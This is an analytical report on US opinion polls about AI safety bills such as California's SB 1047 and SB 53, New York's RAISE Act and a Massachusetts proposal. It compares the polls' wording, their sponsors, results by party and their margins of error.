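| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 82% | 6% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 69% | 17% |

The figures are consistent, with support for strong laws averaging 70 per cent and trust in companies 18 per cent when weighted by group size. The Market Optimists are the only group in which Republicans outnumber Democrats, and they still preferred strong laws to trusting companies by 11 points. This is only a rough guide to Republican opinion, because Diffusion.Au grouped people by their values and feelings about AI. Republicans who are worried about AI are therefore in other groups, and they probably favour regulation more strongly.

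In the same table, Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators were the groups most likely to work in technology, and both consist mostly of men who are excited about AI. Yet they differed by 22 points on strong laws. This suggests that working in technology does not determine a person's view of regulation, though the report gives no figure for tech workers as a whole.

The survey's 200 extra "tech-savvy" respondents do not fill that gap. To qualify, people had to follow the news often, take part in politics, use at least three online platforms and regularly post political or social opinions on social media. They did not have to work in technology, and a software engineer who avoided social media would not have qualified.

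Living near the AI industry did not seem to reduce support for strong AI laws. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 75 per cent of registered voters wanted them. The lowest regional figure was 63 per cent, in Sacramento. Diffusion.Au suggests that people who live close to the Capitol may doubt that new laws change much. But the sample included perhaps 150 registered voters from that region, which would give a margin of error of about ±8 points, so the lower figure may be due to sampling error.

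Diffusion.Au also tested campaign messages, including one from industry that it called "Trust Innovators". Market Optimists preferred this message to the others. Hopeful Regulators, 70 per cent of whom wanted strong laws, gave it an average of 75 out of 100 for how convincing it was, and Alarmed Populists gave it 72. Many people who favoured regulation in principle were therefore open to arguments against it.

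Support for specific rules nevertheless rose after the messages, from 81 to 86 per cent for privacy protections and from 73 to 80 per cent for civil rights protections. Three of the five messages were the researchers' own, so respondents did not hear a balanced set. SB 53 also has little bearing on these policies.

### Trust in governments and companies

Californians who wanted strong AI laws did not necessarily trust the government to enforce them. In TechEquity's survey, 35 per cent trusted the state government to control AI and 59 per cent did not, while 32 per cent trusted the federal government and 64 per cent did not.

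TechEquity subtracted distrust from trust and reported a nine-point advantage for the state. Diffusion.Au then described Californians as nine points "more likely to trust the state government". This is wrong, because the shares who trusted each government were only three points apart. Most of the advantage came from fewer people distrusting the state. Diffusion.Au's claim of a "clear mandate for state-led regulation" is also too strong, because most people did not trust the state to regulate AI. The survey gives stronger evidence that Californians wanted AI laws than that they wanted the state to write them.

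The POLITICO poll asked registered voters whom they would trust to make good policy decisions about how AI should be developed and regulated. Fifty-nine per cent of Republicans trusted the federal government, then under Donald Trump. Fifty-eight per cent of Republicans and 43 per cent of Democrats trusted US technology companies. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to trust the state government or their own party, but the article gives no figures. Amy Lerman, who directs the Possibility Lab, told POLITICO that neither party and neither level of government had the trust of more than half of all voters.

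The 15-point difference between the parties over technology companies is too large to be due to chance. It fits another result from the poll, in which 58 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats felt positive about AI despite its drawbacks. Lerman attributed the Republicans' trust to the industry's closer relations with the Trump administration. If that is right, their trust could decline if those relations weaken.

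How much trust in the industry people report also depends heavily on the question. California Insider's *Most California Voters Say Special Interests Have Too Much Influence on Policy* reports a poll in which 4 per cent of the state's voters had "a lot" of trust in technology companies and their leaders to act in the public's best interests, and 58 per cent had none. POLITICO asked about making good decisions on AI, which some respondents may have taken as a question more about expertise than good intentions.

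Republicans' trust in technology companies could have raised or lowered their support for SB 53. A voter who trusts AI developers might like a law that lets them write their own safety plans, or might see no need for a law. OpenAI's position was closer to the second view. The company had asked Newsom to accept voluntary commitments in place of binding rules, according to POLITICO.

Only 18 per cent of TechEquity's respondents preferred trusting companies to passing strong laws, far below the share in either party who told POLITICO they trusted technology companies on AI policy. The two samples differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many Californians trusted the companies to some extent and still wanted laws. It is less certain that most Republicans felt this way, because neither report on TechEquity's survey gives Republicans' answers to the question about strong laws.

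## Polls on keeping or copying the laws after SB 53 was signed

After Newsom signed SB 53, pollsters could ask about an existing law. Legislators in other states were considering whether to copy it, and some members of Congress wanted a federal law that would override, or preempt, it and similar laws. Most polls on these two subjects came from groups or companies with a stake in the answer.

### Copying the laws in Massachusetts

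In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate took up an economic development bill with a section on AI safety. According to State House News Service's *Poll: Voters Want Guardrails on Large AI Companies* (2026), the bill would require large frontier developers to write safety frameworks and let the Attorney General sue developers that broke the safety rules. A commission would study further steps, such as having outside auditors check compliance. A House committee had dropped the AI safety language from its own version.

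MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,264 registered voters in the state from 23 June to 1 July. The firm drew their names from the voter file and reached them by phone, by text message and online. The stated margin of error is ±3.7 points, adjusted for weighting.

Anthropic paid for the poll. The company had endorsed the safety rules, and in June it urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*), so evidence that voters wanted state rules supported its position. Unlike the advocacy groups that paid for polls on SB 1047, Anthropic would have to obey a Massachusetts law, but the extra burden would probably have been small because it already had similar duties in California.

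The main question described a proposal to require the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Attorney General, with penalties for those that failed to comply. Its examples of these risks included biological weapons, large cyberattacks and events causing mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. Seventy-five per cent of voters supported the proposal, 13 per cent opposed it and 12 per cent had no view.

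GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported that three-quarters of voters favoured regulations that would create a commission. The poll question did not mention a commission or outside auditors, so the result does not measure support for either.

MassINC then told respondents that states including New York and California required the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and asked about similar requirements in Massachusetts. Seventy-nine per cent were in favour and 12 per cent against. The question matched the central duties of SB 53 and the current RAISE Act more closely than any of the 2024 or 2025 polls did, because it added no compulsory tests or safeguards. But the respondents lived in Massachusetts, and hearing that two large states already had such rules may have reassured some of them.

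Earlier questions had also drawn respondents' attention to the dangers of AI. Shortly before describing the proposal, MassINC asked how likely AI was to create serious risks "without regulations and legal safeguards", giving weapons and cyberattacks as examples, and 82 per cent thought it likely. The poll presented almost no arguments against regulation. The main exception was a question on whether respondents worried more about rules slowing useful innovation or about the risks of having no rules, and 11 per cent chose innovation.

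Eighty-one per cent of respondents had heard "not very much" or "nothing at all" about efforts in Massachusetts to write AI safety rules.

### Nine provisions and the party split

MassINC also asked about nine requirements separately. The table gives the percentage of voters who took each position.

| Requirement for big AI companies | Strongly support | All support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report urgent dangers to life within 24 hours | 79 | 91 | 5 |
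| Protect employees who report safety problems | 74 | 88 | 6 |
| Update the safety plan every year | 68 | 87 | 6 |
| Explain publicly how they handle major risks | 66 | 86 | 8 |
| Tell the Attorney General of serious problems within 15 days | 68 | 86 | 7 |
| Check regularly whether systems could cause very serious harm | 70 | 85 | 9 |
| Check whether safety steps are working | 70 | 85 | 7 |
| Explain publicly any major change to the safety plan | 64 | 85 | 8 |
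| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | 56 | 77 | 11 |

The 15-day deadline, the $1 million maximum and the whistleblower protection all have counterparts in SB 53. Voters supported publishing a plan and checking a model for dangers at nearly the same rate. The fine was the least popular item, perhaps because it was the only one with an obvious cost to companies.

Only 50 per cent of respondents supported another part of the proposed law, which would create a state fund for AI companies and research, while 31 per cent opposed it.

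*How Massachusetts Sees AI*, a slide presentation (Koczela, 2026), reports that on average across the nine requirements, 75 per cent of Democrats, 71 per cent of independents and others, and 56 per cent of Republicans were strongly supportive. The 19-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is well outside its margin of error of at most about ±8 points. GBH mistook the Republican figure for the average among all respondents, which was 68 per cent.

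These averages leave out people who "somewhat" supported a requirement, so total Republican support was higher than 56 per cent. The gap in total support may have been smaller, as it was for whistleblower protection in the Carnegie survey of Californians.

In Massachusetts, 66 per cent of voters wanted the state to take a leading role, while 21 per cent wanted it to wait for the federal government. Of those who preferred to wait, 47 per cent, or about 10 per cent of all voters, said Massachusetts should not pass its own rules even if the federal government did nothing.

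### Keeping California's laws in a Republican district

Jay Obernolte, a Republican who represents California's 23rd congressional district, was working on a federal AI bill in spring 2026. Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) covers 866 likely voters in the June primary, whom the firm contacted on 14 and 15 May, mostly by text message. The Tech Oversight Project, which had campaigned for the RAISE Act, commissioned the survey and, in its release *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), called Obernolte "the Big Tech industry's favorite person on Capitol Hill".

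The question was heavily leading. It stated that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" California laws protecting people from AI's most dangerous harms, including massive loss of life and biological and chemical weapons. Respondents could say that Congress should weaken these laws or keep them. The question did not name SB 53, explain what it required or give any reason for changing it.

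Fifty-six per cent wanted to keep the laws, 16 per cent wanted to weaken them and 29 per cent were not sure. Support was modest for such one-sided wording, partly because many respondents were unsure about AI policy in general. On each question about it, between 21 and 29 per cent were unsure.

Public Policy Polling then asked about a candidate for Congress who had voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails". Forty-three per cent said they would be less likely to vote for that candidate, 9 per cent said more likely, and 23 per cent said it would make no difference. More voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had voted to weaken chatbot protections for children (53 per cent) or to speed up data centre construction without local input (56 per cent). These voters seem to have cared less about catastrophic risk than about dangers and costs that would affect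 them more directly.

The published results for the district do not break down answers by party, but the sample was 41 per cent Republican, 35 per cent Democratic and 24 per cent independent. Even if everyone who wanted weaker laws was a Republican, they would have been only about 40 per cent of the Republicans in the sample, so most Republicans polled wanted to keep the laws or were unsure.

The overall result could have been the same even if fewer than half of Republicans wanted to keep the laws. For example, if 75 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of independents chose that answer, about 40 per cent of Republicans would have been enough to produce the result.

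The group ran a similar survey in the Massachusetts district of Lori Trahan, the Democrat working with Obernolte. Tech Oversight Project reported that 63 per cent of the 637 likely voters surveyed there opposed weakening existing laws on catastrophic risk, and 58 per cent would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured doing so. The seven-point difference in opposition between the districts is slightly larger than the margin of error for that difference, about ±5 points. But Massachusetts had no law like SB 53, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much Republicans and Democrats value such a law.

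### Why defending a law is a different test

A voter who would have been indifferent to SB 53 in 2025 could easily have wanted to keep it in 2026, especially after hearing only about the disasters it was meant to prevent. Once a bill becomes law, its critics have to make the case for change, and people with no opinion may prefer to leave things alone. Losing a protection can also feel worse than never having had it.

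The answers also depend on who would change the law, which a choice between "keep" and "weaken" doesn't capture. A Republican who disliked SB 53 might still object to Congress overruling a state, and a strong supporter of AI regulation might give up SB 53 for a tougher national law.

Respondents in the 23rd district could not have considered the exchange, because the question mentioned no federal replacement. Few details of the federal proposal were public at the time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appeared on 4 June, three weeks after the interviews. That day, Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) argued that the proposal would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and endanger laws on child safety and civil rights.

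In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). SB 53 requires no outside audits, so a voter could reasonably consider the federal bill stronger on that point. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor as of 17 September.

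### Whether a federal transparency standard would justify preemption

One poll did put such an exchange to voters. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) gives results from 2,257 likely US voters, whom Tavern Research surveyed through online panels on 24 and 25 November 2025. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, was then leading a coalition against a proposal to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

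In the last question, respondents were told that some people thought blocking state regulation would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies. Fifty-six per cent said states should still be able to add their own rules, and 31 per cent said a federal standard would justify stopping them. Democrats favoured letting states add rules by 64 to 22 per cent and independents by 59 to 30. Republicans split 44 to 40, a difference well within the margin of error of about ±8 points for that group.

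Only 1,468 people answered this question, about two-thirds of the original sample. They had just answered three questions about a fight between Democrats and Republicans over the defence bill, which could have pushed Republicans towards preemption and Democrats away from it.

The previous question offered a similar choice without mentioning transparency. In response, 46 per cent of Republicans wanted a single national standard that states could not exceed, while 38 per cent wanted a federal minimum that states could add to. The small change in wording reversed the Republican lead, so neither answer is good evidence of a firm preference.

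Republicans worried more about the government regulating business too much than too little, by 61 to 25 per cent. On AI they took the opposite view, with 62 per cent worried about too little regulation and 24 per cent about too much.

Demand Progress claimed in its press release that 79 per cent of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption, but according to its tables, only people who identified as Democrats answered that question.

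### An industry poll from the same week

TechNet, a network of technology executives that favours a single national policy, paid for a competing poll. For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult interviewed 1,978 registered voters online from 22 to 24 November. Seventy-one per cent preferred "a single national development policy" on AI, and 29 per cent preferred "50 individual states mandating their own". After further questions, support for a single national policy rose to 75 per cent, including 76 per cent of Republicans and 72 per cent of Democrats.

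This result is easy to reconcile with Demand Progress's. TechNet offered no "not sure" answer and no option for a federal minimum with stricter state rules, which 53 per cent chose in Demand Progress's poll, so people who wanted both federal and state rules had to pick one. The phrase "50 individual states" also sounds chaotic, and the question did not mention that a national policy might cancel protections people already had.

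Most of the questions between the two votes gave reasons to prefer a national policy, such as competition with China and the cost to startups, though one included the argument that federal regulation is too slow. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) had used the same approach in June and found nearly the same movement, from 71 to 76 per cent. Voters clearly liked the idea of a national policy, but the poll did not test whether they would give up SB 53 to get one.

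TechNet's summary also misstates one finding. It says 68 per cent thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the statement they agreed with was about "national security standards", which many people would leave to the federal government.

A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre with no stake in these bills, found that 52 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation. It also found that 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Federal leadership is compatible with state laws, so these answers are consistent with both November polls.

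Opponents of preemption found more right-wing support for their position when they asked only about the ban. Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* reports that 43 per cent of Trump voters opposed putting the ban in the defence bill, 25 per cent supported it and 32 per cent were unsure. The institute, which was campaigning against the ban, claimed elsewhere that "majorities across parties" rejected it, but the figure for Trump voters was below 50 per cent.

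Republican opposition was higher still when the question mentioned children. In a May 2025 Common Sense Media poll on an earlier proposal (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*), 68 per cent of Republicans agreed that Congress should not block state technology laws because doing so could roll back protections for children and teenagers. Common Sense Media campaigns for such protections, and SB 53 is not a child safety law.

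## How support for the 2025 bills compares with support for SB 1047

Support for SB 1047 in California ranged from 28 to 77 per cent within one summer, so any comparison with the RAISE Act's 84 per cent depends heavily on which SB 1047 poll is used. The table lists the polls in which respondents gave their opinion of a state bill. USC's *Katie Porter early frontrunner for California governor* (2024) reports one of them, a university survey of likely voters.

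| Dates | Bill | Pollster and sponsor | Respondents | What the question described | Opponents' arguments given | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May 2024 | SB 1047 | David Binder Research, for a sponsor of the bill | California, 800 likely voters | Testing, safeguards, Attorney General | No | 77 | – |
| 9 July 2024 | SB 1047 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians | Testing, liability | Yes | 59 | 20 |
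| 4–5 August 2024 | SB 1047 | AI Policy Institute | California, 1,000 voters | Probably as in July | Probably | 65 | 25 |
| 9–12 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Bold Decision, for the California Chamber of Commerce | California, 1,005 likely voters | New agency, fines on small startups | Only opponents' | 28 | 46 |
| Late August 2024 | SB 1047 | AI Policy Institute | Californians | Testing, liability | Probably | 70 | – |
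| 11–13 September 2024 | SB 1047 | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | United States, 1,136 registered voters | Testing, safeguards, Attorney General | No | 78 | 12 |
| 13–14 September 2024 | SB 1047 | AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | California, 1,018 likely voters | Safety protocols, audits, new board, Attorney General | Yes | 62 | 25 |
| 12–25 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Cal State Long Beach, with USC | California, 1,685 likely voters | Safety measures for advanced AI | Not stated | 57 | 15 |
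| 15–20 May 2025 | RAISE Act | Beacon Research, client unknown | New York, 1,002 registered voters | Probably testing, safeguards, Attorney General | Not stated | 84 | 8 |
| 23 June–1 July 2026 | Massachusetts proposal | MassINC Polling Group, for Anthropic | Massachusetts, 1,264 registered voters | Risk assessments, safety plans, incident reports, penalties | No | 75 | 13 |
| Same survey | Rules like those in New York and California | MassINC Polling Group, for Anthropic | Same people | Safety plans, incident reports | No | 79 | 12 |

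Dashes mark figures missing from the published summaries. The table omits a poll of only Latino voters and polls on whether Congress should weaken existing laws. SB 53 has no row of its own because no pollster is known to have asked voters about it before it passed.

Support for SB 1047 was 77 per cent in Binder's poll and 28 per cent in the Chamber's less than three months later. The RAISE Act's 84 per cent is 7 points above Binder's figure, 25 above AIPI's July figure of 59 and 56 above the Chamber's, although the bills being compared are the same each time. The RAISE Act question probably omitted the opponents' case, while AIPI's July question gave it three sentences.

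Undecided respondents also explain part of the spread. The USC figures leave 28 per cent of Californians with no view of SB 1047, while Beacon's leave 8 per cent of New Yorkers with no view of the RAISE Act. Among people who took a side, support was 79 per cent for SB 1047 and 91 per cent for the RAISE Act, which narrows the gap from 27 points to 12. The university's release summarises SB 1047 as requiring developers of advanced AI to adopt safety measures. If the question was that brief, many people may have had too little information to form a view. The USC result is still a useful check on the sponsors' polls, because the academics had no apparent stake in the bill and found support 20 points below Binder's.

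### The closest match in wording

The fairest comparison is between Binder's description of SB 1047 and the description of the RAISE Act that Shelter published with Beacon's results. Both cover testing before release, "reasonable safeguards" and enforcement by the Attorney General. They differ mainly in the disasters they give as examples.

Support was 77 per cent in Binder's poll and 84 per cent in Beacon's, a difference of 7 points. Each firm reported a margin of error of ±3.5 points, so the margin on the difference is about ±5 points.

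If both samples behaved like random ones, the true difference would probably lie between 2 and 12 points. Sampling error alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but much else differed between the polls:

- Binder interviewed Californians in 2024, and Beacon interviewed New Yorkers a year later.
- Binder's respondents were likely voters, and Beacon's were registered voters.
- Binder used phone and online interviews with people from the voter file. Beacon interviewed people only online and did not say how it found them.
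- Binder's question described an unnamed proposal. Beacon may have named the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, a title that would be hard to dislike.

YouGov's national poll for Economic Security Project Action used nearly the same description as Binder, but interviewed registered voters online, as Beacon did. It found 78 per cent support, one point more than Binder. The type of voter and the method of interview therefore don't seem to have affected support much, unless several effects cancelled out.

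New York's political makeup could explain a little more of the gap. In Binder's poll, support was 82 per cent among Democrats and 73 per cent among Republicans. New York has about two registered Democrats for every Republican, and weighting the two figures by that ratio gives 79 per cent. The remaining gap between the polls is five points, about the same as the margin of error for comparing them.

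Even one firm's polls can differ by more than seven points without a clear reason. In July 2024, AIPI asked Californians whose arguments on SB 1047 they agreed with most, and 57 per cent chose the supporters'. In early August the figure was 70 per cent, according to AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. The arguments seem to have been much the same in both polls. The opponents' share was 16 per cent both times, but the share who were unsure fell from 27 to 14 per cent. A change in AIPI's methods may explain the difference, as it may explain the rise in support for the bill itself. Binder's and Beacon's methods may have differed in similar ways.

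The seven-point gap suggests that New Yorkers in 2025 supported the idea of compulsory testing and safeguards at least about as much as Californians had in 2024. It is not evidence that voters preferred a narrower bill, because the two descriptions covered essentially the same duties.

### Eight questions about oversight in one survey

In the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) June 2026 national survey, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions, even though the respondents, dates and method were the same. AIPI interviewed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), with a stated margin of error of ±4.2 points. The table follows the wording in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026).

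| Oversight option | Alternative offered | For oversight (%) | Against, or for the alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models for national security risks | Oppose | 59 | 23 |
| Government sets and checks safety standards | Companies set and check their own | 62 | 24 |
| Formal safety review before release | Oppose | 65 | 19 |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
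| Formal review, similar to that for new drugs | Companies mostly test their own models | 68 | 20 |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | 69 | 19 |
| Companies must run safety tests before release | Oppose | 71 | 13 |
| Mandatory safety measures and guardrails | No regulation of AI systems | 78 | 8 |

AIPI attributes the 19-point range to how the questions presented the issue, but the questions also covered different policies. Four of them were about government review before release, and support for it stayed between 65 and 69 per cent even though the arguments and alternatives changed. Support differed more when AIPI asked about other policies. For example, in two questions that gave arguments from each side, 59 per cent supported testing by government experts, while 71 per cent supported a bill making companies run the tests.

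Question order may have contributed to that 12-point difference. The question about government experts was the first on AI policy. Respondents reached the question about company testing after considering an off switch, loss of human control and whistleblowers.

Support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered, even when the policy's wording stays the same. In AIPI's polling, 78 per cent of respondents chose guardrails over no regulation, but 66 per cent chose them over a temporary ban on building more powerful AI. Some people who chose guardrails over no regulation presumably wanted something stricter.

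According to the report, AIPI used split samples to test different framings. But the toplines give separate sample sizes only for questions that some respondents weren't asked, and these eight have none. Everyone therefore seems to have answered all eight, and the survey cannot separate the effects of wording, policy and order.

The range would have been wider with a more varied list of policies. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025) surveyed 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals in March 2025. Average support ran from 38 per cent for slowing AI development to 91 per cent for labelling AI content. The seven-point difference between two polls of different states is small compared with how much support can vary with the question asked.

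### Disclosure and stronger rules put to the same people

Comparing the same respondents' answers about disclosure and about stronger rules is a better way to judge the 2025 bills' narrower design. Three surveys allow a rough comparison.

In the MassINC Polling Group survey, the rules on safety plans and incident reports drew slightly more support than the broader proposal, which added risk assessments and penalties. Total support was four points higher, and strong support was 56 per cent compared with 51 per cent. But respondents always heard the narrower description second, and it told them that New York and California had adopted such rules. The broader proposal also differed greatly from SB 1047, because it lacked compulsory safeguards, a release ban and liability for harm.

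Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on the polling firm's June survey of 1,690 US adults. In the survey, 89 per cent supported making companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before those systems came into use. A smaller share, 80 per cent, supported the stronger step of letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Strong support for this step was ten points lower than for disclosure. The questions gave no opposing arguments. SB 1047 also worked differently, because it barred developers from releasing dangerous models but did not give an agency the power to approve each release.

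*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gave respondents much more information about the drawbacks. The 1,202 adults surveyed read briefings and arguments that experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed. Seventy-nine per cent then favoured government tests before companies could deploy AI that makes important decisions about people, 78 per cent favoured government audits, and 74 per cent favoured making companies tell the government how they trained their AI. The questions concerned decisions in areas such as banking and healthcare, rather than catastrophic risk. The University of Maryland (2025) reported that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but most still supported the rules.

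Disclosure was more popular than the stronger rule in some of these comparisons, equally popular in one, and less popular in others. No gap was larger than nine points. If voters generally prefer disclosure to testing or audits, these surveys suggest the preference is small.

SB 53 could face more resistance over who decides what counts as safe. In AIPI's 2026 survey, 24 per cent wanted companies to set their own standards and judge their own compliance, while 62 per cent wanted the government to do both. SB 53 falls between those options: companies write their own safety frameworks, but the state can fine them for violating them. Some voters who like published safety plans might like them less after learning that companies choose the contents.

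### An experiment that would isolate the design

A pollster could test how the narrower design affects support with a split sample. Half the respondents would read about a bill requiring the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The other half would read about a bill that added mandatory testing, safeguards where tests find danger, and liability for catastrophic harm. The two groups would be alike on average in state, party and familiarity with AI, so any difference in support beyond sampling error would be due to the bills' contents.

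The two descriptions would need the same examples of disaster and the same account of which companies the bill covered. They should be about the same length and leave out the bills' names. Both groups should have a "not sure" option.

Matching the opponents' arguments would be harder. The claim that regulation slows innovation and drives companies away applies to both bills, so using it for both would keep differences in the arguments from skewing the comparison. In a real campaign, though, opponents would attack liability for its effect on open-source developers, while critics of a disclosure law might say that it lets companies set their own standards. The pollster could give half of each group the same arguments for both bills and the other half the arguments most likely to appear in a campaign. This would show how the bills' contents affect support and how much of that effect remains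 when voters hear more realistic arguments.

The sample would have to be larger than in an ordinary state poll. If support were about 75 per cent, detecting a five-point difference four times out of five would take roughly 1,200 people for each bill, before allowing for weighting. Detecting the same difference among Republicans alone would take about as many Republicans for each bill. Adding a third version of the bill, with testing but no liability, would help show which provision mattered, but would require another 1,200 interviews.

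No published experiment appears to have made this comparison. The nearest is a study by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly and independently varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, put governments or technology companies in charge, and called for national or international regulation, so they could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

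Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Government control had about a quarter of that effect. Americans preferred safety and government control, but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Even proposals with the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

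If voters judged frontier AI bills in the same way, two bills presented as safety measures might get similar support even if they imposed quite different duties. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and did not vary testing, disclosure or liability. Their company-run option was also self-regulation, which is weaker than SB 53's combination of company-written plans and state enforcement.

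## Did the narrower design soften opposition?

The polls do not show that the narrower design won over Republicans, and no known poll tested it on people close to the tech industry. The clearest changes came from Anthropic and Governor Newsom, who both backed SB 53 after declining to back SB 1047.

### The party gap in six polls

The table gives support by party in the polls that asked about SB 1047 or the RAISE Act and published party results.

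| Poll | Opponents' arguments given | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | Yes | 71% | 51% | 44% | 27 | ±12 |
| AIPI, early August 2024 | Probably | 72% | 62% | 57% | 15 | ±12 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 2024 | Yes | 68% | 58% | 53% | 15 | ±9 |
| YouGov, United States, September 2024 | No | 85% | – | 71% | 14 | ±5 |
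| Binder, May 2024 | No | 82% | 73% | 73% | 9 | ±7 |
| Beacon, RAISE Act, May 2025 | Not stated | 87% | 71% | 82% | 5 | ±6 |

The margins are estimates. Those for AIPI's polls assume that Democrats were 45 per cent of each sample and Republicans 25 per cent.

Beacon's five-point party gap is the smallest, which might mean that Republicans found the RAISE Act easier to accept than SB 1047. Even if the gap did fall, that would not show that Republicans preferred a disclosure law, because the description Shelter published closely matches Binder's and covers testing and safeguards.

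Another possible explanation is that some polls presented the opponents' arguments. The gap was at least 15 points in all three AIPI polls, which presented or probably presented those arguments, and smaller in the other three. YouGov presented no opposing arguments and still found a gap of 14 points, but its respondents came from the whole country, and Republicans elsewhere may differ from those in California. Six polls are too few to separate the effect of the arguments from those of place, date and method.

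The best comparison is between Republicans in the two state polls with similar descriptions. David Binder Research found 73 per cent of them in favour of SB 1047's main duties, and Beacon found 82 per cent in favour of the RAISE Act. Neither firm published the number of Republicans it interviewed. If Binder had about 210 and Beacon about 240, the margin of error on the nine-point difference would be:

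1.96 × √(73 × 27 ÷ 210 + 82 × 18 ÷ 240) ≈ 7.7 points

Beacon's stated margin of error implies that weighting reduced precision somewhat, which raises the sampling error on the difference to about 8 points. The difference is barely larger than that, even before accounting for the changes in state, year and interview method. The change in the party gap, from nine points to five, is well within its margin of error of about ±9 points.

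A small party gap can also wrongly suggest agreement. When the AI Policy Institute told respondents who backed and who criticised SB 1047 in September 2024, the gap shrank to three points, mainly because Democratic support fell. Among Republicans, 38 per cent sided with the critics, slightly more than the 35 per cent who had preferred the opponents' arguments earlier in the survey.

MassINC's 2026 poll in Massachusetts is the only one with results by party for a proposal built mainly on disclosure. It found a 19-point gap between the parties, counting only strong support. That gap is not comparable with the gaps in the table, but it gives no reason to think that disclosure rules remove the difference between the parties.

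### When the question includes the costs

Opponents of these bills can reasonably object that polls overstate support when they leave out costs. This objection applies fully to Binder's question and probably to Beacon's.

Opponents' arguments matter most for Republicans. Democratic support was 10 to 14 points lower in the three AIPI polls than in Binder's results, while Republican support was 16 to 29 points lower. The polls used different methods, so the arguments may not account for the whole difference. But if they reduced Republican support for the RAISE Act by as much, Beacon's 82 per cent would fall to between 53 and 66 per cent, much closer to the results for SB 1047 in AIPI's later polls.

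The Chamber of Commerce's poll found only 28 per cent in favour of SB 1047, but its question was one-sided and inaccurate, so it is weak evidence for the objection. Rosenblatt also published no party breakdown, so the poll cannot show whether Republicans reacted more strongly than Democrats. AIPI's polls are a better guide to how voters respond to a fair argument about costs, and in those polls supporters still outnumbered opponents by a wide margin.

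The narrower design may have helped by weakening opponents' arguments. In 2024, as Transformer reported, opponents of SB 1047 warned that liability would stifle small developers and claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail for other people's misuse of their products. They objected to SB 53 over paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Voters might find those points less alarming than the loss of jobs or startups. If so, SB 53 would have kept more of its support during a public campaign than SB 1047 did, even if both had started with the same level of support. No known poll tested the newer arguments on voters.

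### Tech workers and people who agree with the industry

People can be close to the industry by working in it or by accepting its arguments. AIPI measured both in July 2024 and found that the two groups were quite different.

Tech workers supported SB 1047 by 64 to 17 per cent, according to AIPI's *New Poll*. Sixty-five per cent agreed most with the supporters' arguments and 15 per cent with the opponents', about the same as the 16 per cent of other respondents who agreed most with the opponents. By 59 to 20 per cent, tech workers said California should lead on regulating AI rather than avoid harsh rules that could drive companies away.

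AIPI did not publish the number of tech workers in the sample, but its other results allow an estimate. Support for the proposed Frontier Model Division was 71 per cent among tech workers, 51 per cent among other respondents and 53 per cent overall. To produce that total, tech workers had to be about a tenth of the weighted sample:

(53 − 51) ÷ (71 − 51) = 0.10

Because of rounding, tech workers' true share of the sample could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent. If it was a tenth, their results after weighting were about as precise as those from 35 interviews. A second poll of the same size would have needed to find about 84 per cent support among tech workers to show a clear rise from 64. Few tech workers were opposed to begin with, so a milder bill could not have reduced their opposition much, and an ordinary state poll would probably have missed a modest change.

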